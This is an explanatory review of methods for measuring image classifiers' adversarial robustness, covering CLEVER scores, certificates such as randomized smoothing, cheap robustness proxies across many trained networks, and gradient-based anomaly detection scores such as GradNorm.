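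The last column is more damaging, because a successful attack at a smaller distance than the score proves that the score is not a lower bound for that image. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance on almost a quarter of the images, though usually by a small amount. For one digit classifier, even the average score of 2.565 exceeded the average attack distance of 1.923. That network had a defense called bounded ReLU, which caps the output of each unit. When Weng and colleagues counted any wrong class as a success, the defense lowered the average attack distance from 1.500 to 1.337 but raised the CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833. On CIFAR-10, the same defense lowered both numbers.

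For ℓ∞, the scores were far below the attack distances. ResNet-50 had an average score of 0.002, while the better attack needed a distance of 0.012. These scores could be valid lower bounds, but an evaluator can't tell whether the sixfold gap comes from a weak attack or a loose estimate.

A better check compares the estimate of L with guaranteed bounds. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) did this and found that CLEVER's estimates were about 1% too low on average, which would make the score about 1% too high. In one case, however, CLEVER estimated L at around 127 for a network whose estimates at every other stage of training were below 4. Only the guaranteed bounds could show that this was an error rather than a real spike.

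### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow objects that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. In his counterexample, an ordinary, vulnerable network rounds each pixel value to one of 255 evenly spaced steps before processing it. The rounding hardly changes the predictions, so the network stays vulnerable. But a rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER gives the network the same score as a constant function, which no change to the input can fool.

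CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The theory then applies, but he can make the ramps narrow enough that the chance of any sample landing on one is arbitrarily small. He adds that a similar failure can happen by accident, when units inside a network saturate until the computer rounds their gradients to zero. CLEVER doesn't detect when this happens, so a user can't tell whether a high score means that the network is robust or that the estimate has failed.

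Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that the score is a tool for people who know how the network processes its input. If the network contains a rounding step, such users can bypass it when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet network. With a random wrong class as the target, the average score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with coarser color levels and to 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the masking did not raise the score. They add that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and that sampling at many points helps it get past regions where the gradient is masked.

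The reply deals with the rounding example, but only because the evaluator knows about the rounding. Goodfellow had already written that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if its user knows what removes the gradient and can correct for it. Using logits doesn't help when units deeper in the network saturate. The score also still comes from a sample, so the objection that it is not a bound still applies.

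The reply also introduces a second-order score, which uses the gradient at the image and the largest curvature in the ball. With gradient length b and curvature a, the bound is

(−b + √(b² + 2a × m(x))) ÷ a

For a margin of 2, b = 5 and a = 10, this gives 0.31 instead of 0.40. As the curvature approaches zero, the result approaches 0.40. The formula applies only to networks with smooth units, and CLEVER still has to estimate the largest curvature by sampling. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages for random target classes, 0.049 and 0.036, while the attack distance was 0.264.

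### Certificates as the alternative

Proving an upper limit on L, instead of sampling it, gives a real bound. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) does this with a method called Fast-Lip. Dividing the margin by this limit may underestimate the distance, but cannot overestimate it.

Interval bound propagation instead starts with a range for each pixel value and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The ranges for the last layer are the logit ranges that a verifier checks.

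The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy the first pixel, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that at the time nobody had made any layer-by-layer method work on networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing avoids the layers. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to an image, runs the original network on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The new classifier's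 prediction then cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

The proof treats the original network as a black box. Altering the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the class probabilities can change. In the worst case, the network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the probability of the top class drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. With two classes, this probability stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.58. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. If the original classifier is linear with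 two classes, R equals the margin divided by the length of its gradient.

Smoothing gives a certificate and CLEVER does not, although both rely on random samples. In smoothing, each noisy copy either gets the top class or doesn't, and the share that do gives a confidence limit on p_A that holds for any network. No such limit exists for the largest gradient in a region, which CLEVER estimates, because a spot too small for any sample to hit could have a gradient of any size. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted at most a 0.1% chance that a radius was too large. The number of copies also limits the radius they can certify, which is at most about 0.95 with σ = 0.25, even when all 100,000 copies get the same class.

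On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of test images and certifiably correct on 49% at a radius of 0.5. Another, smoothed with more noise, was certifiably correct on 12% at a radius of 3, but its ordinary accuracy was only 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

### What a certificate does not cover

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who deploys the underlying network without the noise gets no guarantee. The smoothed classifier also abstains when no class has a clear lead among its predictions for the noisy copies of an image. With 100 noisy copies per image, it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images, and an attacker can raise that rate with changes smaller than the certified radius.

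The guarantee covers only changes within a set ℓ2 distance of the input. An ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values, and changing each by one level out of 255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. A radius of 0.58 therefore doesn't cover even a one-level change to the whole image, let alone fog or a rotated camera.

A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right, since a wrong prediction can be just as stable. Each certificate applies to a single input. A certified accuracy of 49% is a share of the test images, and that share may be lower for images from another source. The software that produces certificates can also fail, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

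### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Several recent measures involve neither an attack nor a proof, so only a comparison with other results can show what they are worth.

*NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) adds small random noise to an input and measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change, which it calls the neuron cover change rate. A lower rate is supposed to mean a more robust network. For both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the paper tested one normally trained network and two trained on adversarial inputs. Under the PGD attack, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy, while the other two had 47.19% and 47.32%. On both datasets, the normally trained network had a clearly higher change rate than the other two.

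So the measure can tell an undefended network from a defended one, but the two defended CIFAR-10 networks are too alike to show whether it can make finer distinctions. Its use of random noise is another reason for caution. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) plotted the logit margin around an image and found the boundary much further away in a random direction than in the direction of an attack. For a linear model with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, random noise typically moves the margin only about 1/55 as far as the worst change of the same ℓ2 size. Small noise can still reflect the average size of a gradient, but it is likely to miss a few steep directions, and the change rate ignores the margin.

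*RDI* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a network separates its classes. It takes a list of numbers from near the end of the network for each unaltered test input, and groups the inputs by predicted class. *IntraD* is the average distance from an input to the center of its class, and *InterD* is the average distance from the class centers to their common center. Then

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) ÷ (the larger of the two)

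With an *InterD* of 5 and an *IntraD* of 2, RDI is 0.6. A higher value is supposed to mean more robustness. Calculating RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for PGD.

The study compared RDI with the average success rate of four attacks on five image datasets, with six or seven networks each, and with one attack on a speech dataset with five networks. RDI ranked the networks in exactly the same order as the attacks on all six datasets. This is weaker evidence on two of them, because ordinary accuracy gives the same order on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and gets only one neighboring pair wrong on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy doesn't reproduce the order on the other three image datasets, so RDI adds information there.

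The attacks were also weak. For CIFAR-10, PGD had a budget of 0.1 but took ten steps of 0.0025, which add up to only a quarter of that budget. Between 9% and 25% of the attacks failed, even though all these networks were undefended. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, PGD reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero with a budget less than a third as large. The ranking that RDI matched may therefore reflect how well the networks resist unfinished attacks.

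Talluri tested a variant on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with AutoAttack as the reference, and reports a Kendall correlation of 0.82. This test is harder because the attack is stronger and all the networks are defended. But the variant measures distances between pairs of class centers, so the result doesn't directly validate the original formula. Talluri also chose the thresholds for "high" and "low" robustness on the same ten networks, so they may not hold for other networks.

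RDI doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. However, it depends only on how the network responds to unaltered inputs. Two networks that respond identically to the test images have the same RDI, even if tiny changes to those images make only one of them fail. Any link between RDI and robustness therefore depends on the kinds of networks that training usually produces.

Measures from 2026 have similar support. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) measures how sharply the output probabilities respond to small changes in the input, and compares this measure with 20-step attacks on samples of 500 images. Its stated aim is to validate a correlation, not to rank networks under the strongest attacks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that its spectral robustness score correlates with errors under FGSM and PGD and on blurred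 and noisy images. The blur and noise results are useful because they don't depend on how well an attack searched. A handful of networks is still a small sample for a correlation, but a separate study has tested measures that take little compute on 1,344 models.

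## How well cheap measures track robustness across many models

RDI was validated on at most seven networks per dataset, too few to show whether a measure still works when networks are trained differently. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, tested 17 measures on them, and concluded that no measure is perfect. They mainly compared the measures with something other than robustness itself, which changes what the correlations mean.

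### Eight training choices and one target

The networks cover three architectures and four training methods: ordinary training, basic adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Ordinary training uses no attack, and the other three methods used an attack of either one or ten steps, which makes seven combinations of method and step count. The networks were trained at four batch sizes, with or without each of four options: adversarial changes to the weights, altered copies of the images, extra data and early stopping. This gives 7 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,344 networks.

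The measures belong to five families: the size of the weights, margins, smoothness (how much the output changes under attack), flatness (how little the loss rises when the weights change) and the size of gradients. Kim and colleagues computed the measures on the training images, and they computed eight of the measures both before and after an attack.

They then ran a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels on the training and test images, and calculated the robust generalization gap:

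gap = robust accuracy on training images − robust accuracy on test images

The gap between robustness on training images and on test images matters because adversarial training often overfits. Some networks withstood adversarial attacks on every training image but on at most 65% of test images. Measuring the gap with AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. On 30 RobustBench networks, the gaps measured with PGD and AutoAttack agreed closely, with two exceptions.

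### Kendall's tau and Simpson's paradox

Without ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the same order in both lists. Here a positive tau means that larger values of the measure tend to go with larger gaps.

The total tau, over all networks at once, can mislead. Consider six invented networks:

| Training method | Batch size | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 1 | 10 |
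| A | 128 | 2 | 12 |
| A | 256 | 3 | 14 |
| B | 64 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 128 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 256 | 6 | 6 |

Within each method, the measure and the gap rise together, so tau is 1. But in all nine pairs of networks from different methods, the network with the higher measure has the smaller gap. Tau over all 15 pairs is therefore (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

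Kim and colleagues average tau in two ways. The first average, ψ, comes from earlier work and varies one training choice while holding the others fixed. For batch size, they compute tau over each set of four networks that differ only in batch size, then average the results. The second average, π, holds one choice fixed and varies the others. For architecture, they compute tau over the 448 networks of each architecture, then average the three values. They introduced π because the tau values averaged in ψ varied so much that the average could hide the underlying trend.

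Holding a choice such as architecture fixed can change how well a weight norm correlates with the gap. The logarithm of a product of layer norms ranges from about 50 to 100 for the smallest architecture and from 140 to 200 for a larger one. Its total tau is 0.18, but its π for architecture, which compares networks with the same architecture, is 0.37. Boundary thickness, a measure related to the margin, has a total tau of −0.02 but correlates strongly with the gap among networks that had basic adversarial training.

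### No measure is perfect

The table gives results for four measures. The number after ± is the standard deviation of the taus behind each average.

| Measure | Total tau | ψ, varying attack steps | ψ, varying training method | π, fixing training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.84 ± 0.55 | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.38 |
| Input gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.62 ± 0.78 | −0.29 ± 0.36 | −0.45 ± 0.28 |
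| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.38 ± 0.92 | 0.47 ± 0.39 | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.98 | 0.07 ± 0.41 | −0.11 ± 0.24 |

The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. The input gradient norm is the average length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed on unaltered images. Path norm measures the size of the weights by multiplying the squared weights along each path through the network and summing the products over all paths. Estimated sharpness is the rise in loss when the weights move a short distance in a direction chosen to increase it.

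Kim and colleagues conclude from these large spreads that no measure is perfect, but some of the spread follows from how tau is calculated. The number of attack steps has only two values, so each tau compares one pair of networks and must be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Without ties, an average of −0.62 means that the gradient norm and the gap moved in opposite directions in 81% of pairs, and the standard deviation must then be 0.78. The spreads for π are better evidence because each group has hundreds of networks. Even the margin's tau depends heavily on the training method.

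A measure that does well on average can still fail completely in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, tested 24 measures of ordinary generalization, which involves no attack. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one choice, with ten networks per setting. For every measure, they found at least one pair where it always predicted the wrong direction. They argue for judging a measure by its worst setting.

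### A small gap is not robustness

A network that fails on every attacked image has a robust accuracy of 0% on both training and test images, so its gap is zero. A network with a robust accuracy of 95% on training images and 55% on test images has a gap of 40 points but is far more robust.

Networks with larger input gradients had smaller gaps between training and test robustness. This is surprising because a larger gradient should make a network easier to fool, since dividing the margin by the gradient's size gives a rough estimate of the minimal adversarial distance. Overfitting is a plausible reason. As a network becomes confident about its training images, its loss on them approaches zero and so does the gradient of that loss, while robustness on test images lags behind. Networks with no robustness at all do not explain the correlation, because tau strengthened from −0.42 to −0.63 when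 Kim and colleagues kept only networks whose average cross-entropy on attacked training images was at most 1.5.

They also report correlations with test robustness. For the input gradient norm, the total tau is −0.17, so models with smaller gradients tended to be slightly more robust. The tau for path norm drops from 0.35 to 0.02, and the tau for the margin on attacked images drops from 0.79 to 0.60. Among measures that require no attack, the strongest tau is 0.44, which means that 72% of pairs agree. That measure is high when the tenth percentile of the margins on training images is close to zero. The study's 17 measures don't include the estimate that divides the margin by the gradient.

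The margin's tau of 0.79 with the gap largely follows from how the two are defined. The margin on an attacked image is positive exactly when the network still classifies that image correctly, so its average tends to rise with robust accuracy on the training images, which is the first term of the gap. In a check that supports this explanation, Kim and colleagues grouped networks by their cross-entropy on attacked training images, in steps of 0.1, so that the networks in a group fitted those images about equally well. Within the groups, the margin's average tau fell to 0.13, while the input gradient norm still averaged −0.35, the strongest of any measure.

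Measuring the margin on attacked images also takes a lot of compute. On CIFAR-10, it requires attacking the 50,000 training images, about five times as many attacks as measuring robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They report that the input gradient norm and several margin measures correlated consistently with the gap on all three datasets. Their threshold was an absolute tau of at least 0.25. This is rather low, since at a tau of 0.25 the two rankings agree on only 62.5% of pairs.

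### Predicting robustness for architectures outside the fit

Two other studies predict robust accuracy directly. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked 6,466 small architectures, more networks than Kim and colleagues had, but all trained with a single recipe and without adversarial training. The size of a network's input gradients and the largest curvature of its loss both tracked robust accuracy well at small perturbation budgets but not at larger ones. The gradient result is unsurprising, because gradients describe a network only close to the image.

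In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) used the same architectures to test 15 measures, most of which need only an untrained network. They fitted a predictor to 80% of the architectures and tested it on the other 20%. The table gives R² on that 20% for CIFAR-10. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. Attacks had a budget of one level.

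| Accuracy to predict | R², most important single measure | R², all 15 measures |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| FGSM | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| PGD | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD | 0.002 | 0.66 |
| Square Attack | 0.16 | 0.75 |

A single measure was enough to predict ordinary accuracy but useless for predicting accuracy under PGD attack. All 15 measures together predicted accuracy under attack much better. However, the held-out architectures had the same building blocks and training as the rest, so the predictor might fail on a network trained differently.

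### Measures that change when performance does not

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many generalization measures are fragile, meaning that a small change in training can alter them greatly while test error barely changes. They studied ordinary test error, but several of their measures also appear in Kim and colleagues' study.

Path norm is their main example. They trained a standard image classifier on training sets of increasing size from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. With one common optimizer, path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimizer at the same learning rate, it rose and fell around 0.1. Cutting that optimizer's learning rate to a tenth of its original value raised path norm to 100,000 or more.

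Zhang and Louis also compared networks of the same architecture whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. In a typical pair, path norm differed by a factor of about 2.9 and a margin measure by a factor of about 1.2. The number of parameters was identical because the architecture was the same. But they point out that it is not enough for a measure to be stable across such networks. In Kim and colleagues' study, the number of parameters had a total tau of only −0.03 with the gap.

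In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves every output unchanged. The adversarial inputs also stay the same, but a measure of weight size can grow by orders of magnitude. Input gradients and margins avoid this problem, but rescaling the logits still changes them without changing any prediction.

Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a measure to report how it responds to the optimizer and learning rate, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps changing after training error reaches zero. A version of these checks for robustness would test whether networks with similar robust accuracy also have similar values of the measure.

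### Watching an attack step by step

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether the course of an attack reveals how robust a network is. The study compared three copies of a small Fashion-MNIST network, one trained normally and two trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Durgule ran a 20-step PGD attack and recorded the loss, the agreement between successive gradients, and the step at which the network first made an error.

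| Training | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 73% | 8% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 75% | 68% |

The average losses of the two defended networks followed similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. From this similarity and the difference between 8% and 68%, Durgule concludes that loss curves are not a reliable measure of robustness. But the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, so we would expect them to be similar.

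The gradients are stronger evidence for Durgule's general point. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for one defended network and 0.20 for the other, even though the two had nearly the same robust accuracy at that budget. Gradient stability was therefore a poor sign of robustness, at least for this pair.

Durgule found that the step at which the first error occurred separated the networks most clearly. This measure partly repeats the result of the attack, because the attack failed on any image that survives all 20 steps. It can also do little to separate the two defended networks at 0.1, because their accuracies imply that at least 85% and 89% of the images they classify correctly would survive.

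### Using a correlation for a new network

A tau computed over existing networks does not predict a new network's robust accuracy. To do that, researchers have to convert the measure into a predicted accuracy and report the typical error in percentage points. They should test the predictor on training methods left out of the fitting, since a new network may come from a method not yet tried when the predictor was fitted. The prediction should also beat one based on ordinary accuracy alone, and it should state a budget, because Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defenses changes with the budget.

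Kim and colleagues fitted predictors to some of their networks and tested them on the rest. A combination of four measures reached an average tau of 0.82, but the target was again the gap, and three of the four measures require an attack. When they used linear regression to predict test robustness instead, R² was between 0.04 and 0.48, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for the gap.

Choosing among several networks requires only a ranking, but even then a high tau guarantees little. Suppose a measure ranks 20 networks perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 19 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is 0.8, yet anyone who picks the top-ranked network gets the worst. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) proves general limits of this kind for choosing a candidate on each of several tasks. With five candidates, tau must reach 0.9998 to guarantee an average loss of at most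 five percentage points. This limit covers the worst case, and most choices will turn out better. Attacking the few highest-ranked networks before choosing would catch the error in the example, but it would miss the best network if the measure ranked it too low to be tested.

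## How gradient-based anomaly scores are computed

Even the most robust network will fail on some inputs, so its users may also want an anomaly score for each new input. One way to get a score is to begin a training step and stop before the weights change. The network processes the input, a loss function compares the output with some label, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss layer by layer, starting from the output. The size or direction of the gradient then serves as the score.

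The gradient is meant to reflect how much the network would have to change to fit an input, so an unfamiliar input should require more change than one that resembles the training data. But training uses the correct label, which is unknown once the network is in use. Each method therefore needs a substitute for the label, and the choice of substitute can change whether a high score indicates a familiar or an unfamiliar input.

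### Four choices

The simplest substitute for the true label is the network's predicted label. A uniform label gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. A confounding label mixes classes in a way that never occurred in training, for example by marking one picture as both a dog and a horse. Some methods use no label and compute the gradient of a logit or a log-likelihood.

Methods also differ in whether they use the input gradient or the parameter gradient, and in how many layers they cover. Backpropagation reaches the last layer first, so a method that uses only that layer's weights can stop almost immediately, while one that uses all the layers or the input gradient needs a full backward pass.

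The method must then reduce the gradient to one number or a short list of numbers. Some methods measure the gradient's size with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. Others ignore size and compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions.

### Why unusual inputs can have larger or smaller gradients

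Two different scores are called GradNorm, and they are read in opposite directions. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed the original in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It is the norm of the parameter gradient for a uniform label, and it tends to be larger on familiar inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the name for the norm of the input gradient for the predicted label, which it describes as often larger on unusual inputs.

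The label accounts for the reversal. A classifier's last layer multiplies a list of numbers, called features, by its weights to produce the logits. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient for the weight that connects feature i to class j is

feature i × (probability of class j − label value for class j)

so the ℓ1 norm over the whole layer is the sum of the features, ignoring signs, times the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities and label. Suppose a familiar input has features that add up to 3, an unusual one has features that add up to 1.2, and all features are positive.

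| | Familiar input | Unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of features | 3 | 1.2 |
| Probabilities | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Total difference from uniform label | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| **Gradient norm, uniform label** | **3.4** | **0.16** |
| Total difference from predicted label | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Gradient norm, predicted label** | **0.6** | **1.44** |

A confident prediction is far from a uniform label and close to the predicted label, so the familiar input has the larger gradient with the uniform label and the smaller gradient with the predicted one. The familiar input also has larger features, which increase its gradient with either label. This widens the gap between the two inputs when the label is uniform and narrows it when the predicted label is used.

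Huang and colleagues observed this reversal in the last layer of a real network. Gradients were larger on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones when computed with the uniform label, but smaller when computed with the predicted label. With the predicted label, the gradient sizes for the two groups also overlapped heavily.

The calculation applies to the last layer of a network with softmax and cross-entropy. The input gradient is computed from the same differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, so it also tends to be small when the network confidently agrees with the label. However, it also depends on how strongly each logit responds to changes in the pixels. Methods that use another loss need a separate check.

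### GradNorm

Most of the ideas still in use come from the scores introduced between 2020 and 2024, but the results reported for those scores are out of date because they were measured on the image classifiers of those years and compared with detectors from the same period.

GradNorm is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax probabilities, a measure of how different two distributions are. It differs from cross-entropy with a uniform label only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient:

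GradNorm = sum over the last layer's weights of |∂(cross-entropy with uniform label)/∂(weight)|

A low GradNorm score marks the input as unusual. Huang and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on ImageNet, using unusual images from four collections that share no classes with ImageNet. The average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the largest softmax probability and 0.83 for the energy score, another score computed from the logits. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images, GradNorm also accepted 55% of the unusual ones, which is a high error rate but lower than the energy score's 71%.

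GradNorm's performance depends on the choice of layers and norm. Using the weights of all layers lowered the AUROC to 0.81, and using only the first block of layers lowered it to 0.76. The ℓ1 norm did better than the ℓ2 norm on all four collections. Huang and colleagues compared layers and norms on the same collections they used for the main result, which may make that result look slightly too good, although they describe GradNorm as free of settings that need tuning. In a separate test of five network sizes, the AUROC was 0.84 and 0.85 for the two smallest networks and 0.79 for the largest, so GradNorm may not work as well on bigger networks.

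### Confounding labels and purview

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use a label that marks every class as present. They motivate it with the example of a dog and horse classifier given the label "car". If the picture is familiar, the network only has to connect features it has already learned to the new label. It also has to learn new features for an unfamiliar picture, so they expect a larger gradient.

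Their loss is binary cross-entropy, which converts each logit z separately into a probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With every class marked as present, it becomes

J = −(1/C) × (log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) + … + log σ(z_C))

One method computes the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient of the loss J with respect to each set of weights or biases in the network. These norms are the input to a small second network trained to separate familiar images from unusual ones.

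In the last layer, the difference for each class is now σ(z) − 1, so the softmax calculation no longer applies. For the cat photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the absolute differences add up to 0.82. Subtracting 5 from every logit raises that sum to 2.86 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so softmax confidence doesn't determine the size of this gradient. Lee and AlRegib found larger gradients on unfamiliar images in a network trained on handwritten digits, more clearly in some layers than in others, but the label doesn't guarantee this result in other networks. Their detector doesn't require larger gradients on unfamiliar images, since it learns from examples which norms should be high or low.

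For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.998 against photographs of house numbers and 0.932 against TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs. On TinyImageNet, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those typical of each class, reached 0.997. The detector also had an AUROC above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise, blur or snow. For traffic signs with the mildest level of noise, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

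The detector had a large advantage in reaching these high figures because Lee and AlRegib trained it on unusual images from the same collection they used to test it. Someone who deploys a network usually has no such sample. When Huang and colleagues retrained the detector with random noise in place of the unusual images, it accepted unusual images at a rate about 15 percentage points higher than GradNorm did.

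Two later papers extend the method. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied it to adversarial images. The detector was again trained on both normal and anomalous images. On one CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across six attacks. It scored 0.96 on PGD, compared with 0.76 for the Mahalanobis detector, but only 0.93 on the one-step FGSM attack, compared with over 0.99 for the Mahalanobis detector.

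*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's purview as the additional capacity it would need to represent inputs that differ from its training data. For example, a network that has learned the digits 0, 6 and 7 can use what it learned about straight lines to represent a 1, while a network that has learned only 0 and 6 has just curves and intersections to work with. The same input can therefore be more anomalous for one network than for another. The paper's largest AUROC gains over earlier methods are 2.7% for unusual images, 19.8% for adversarial ones and 35.6% for corrupted ones, but these are not typical. Gradients are only loosely linked to purview, because a gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, not the total change the network would need.

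### GraN and a smoothed copy of the input

*Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples* (Lust and Condurache, 2021) describes a score called GraN. The network first classifies the original image, then processes a slightly blurred copy. The loss compares the output for the copy with the class predicted for the original. GraN takes the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of this loss with respect to each layer's parameters, and a logistic regression turns these norms into a probability that the prediction is wrong.

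Blurring removes fine detail, including much of what an attacker adds. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.3 on the blurred copy. The total difference from the predicted label then rises from 0.2 to 1.4. With cross-entropy loss and unchanged features, this makes the last layer's gradient seven times as large. GraN therefore fits the explanation for predicted labels, at least in the last layer. For the other layers, the logistic regression learns how to weight each norm.

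GraN had an average AUROC of 0.94 for adversarial images and 0.99 for unusual ones across two network designs and three training sets. The Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.94 and 0.98 but needed hundreds of thousands of additional parameters, while GraN needed a few hundred at most. Lust and Condurache trained both detectors separately for each attack and each set of unusual images, so these averages do not measure how well GraN would detect an attack it was not trained on.

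### Geometric gradient analysis

Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, compare the input gradients for all possible labels. For each class i, they compute the gradient of the loss as if i were the correct answer and keep only the sign of each entry. Calling the result sᵢ, they fill a table with the cosine similarities

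cᵢⱼ = (sᵢ · sⱼ) ÷ (|sᵢ| × |sⱼ|)

On ordinary images, the gradients for the classes the network did not predict tend to point in similar directions, and the gradient for the predicted class points the opposite way. On unusual and adversarial images, the gradients are less aligned.

Part of this pattern follows from confidence alone. With cross-entropy, the gradient for label i is the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients, minus the gradient of logit i. Suppose there are ten classes whose logit gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. If the network is almost certain of one class, with the remaining probability spread evenly, the gradients for any two other labels have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of about −0.75 with the predicted class's gradient. If all ten classes are equally likely, every pair has a similarity of −0.11.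 This calculation leaves out the step that keeps only signs. Confidence doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Schwinn and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, average similarity separated some kinds of input that softmax confidence did not.

Schwinn and colleagues summarize the table in ten numbers, such as the average and the standard deviation, computed separately for pairs that include the predicted class and pairs that don't. An outlier detector learns the usual values from correctly classified training images, so it needs no examples of attacks or unusual inputs. They report that the method outperformed earlier ones at detecting both, and that attackers who knew about the detector still found it difficult to evade.

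### The Fisher-information approach for generative models

A generative model learns to produce new examples like its training data, and many can also compute an input's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to it. Models trained on CIFAR-10 often assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so a low likelihood is not a reliable sign of an unusual input. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, instead use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which can be computed without a label.

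Converting an image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changes its likelihood, even though the picture is the same. The parameter gradient stays the same, because the conversion only adds a term to the log-likelihood that doesn't depend on the model's weights.

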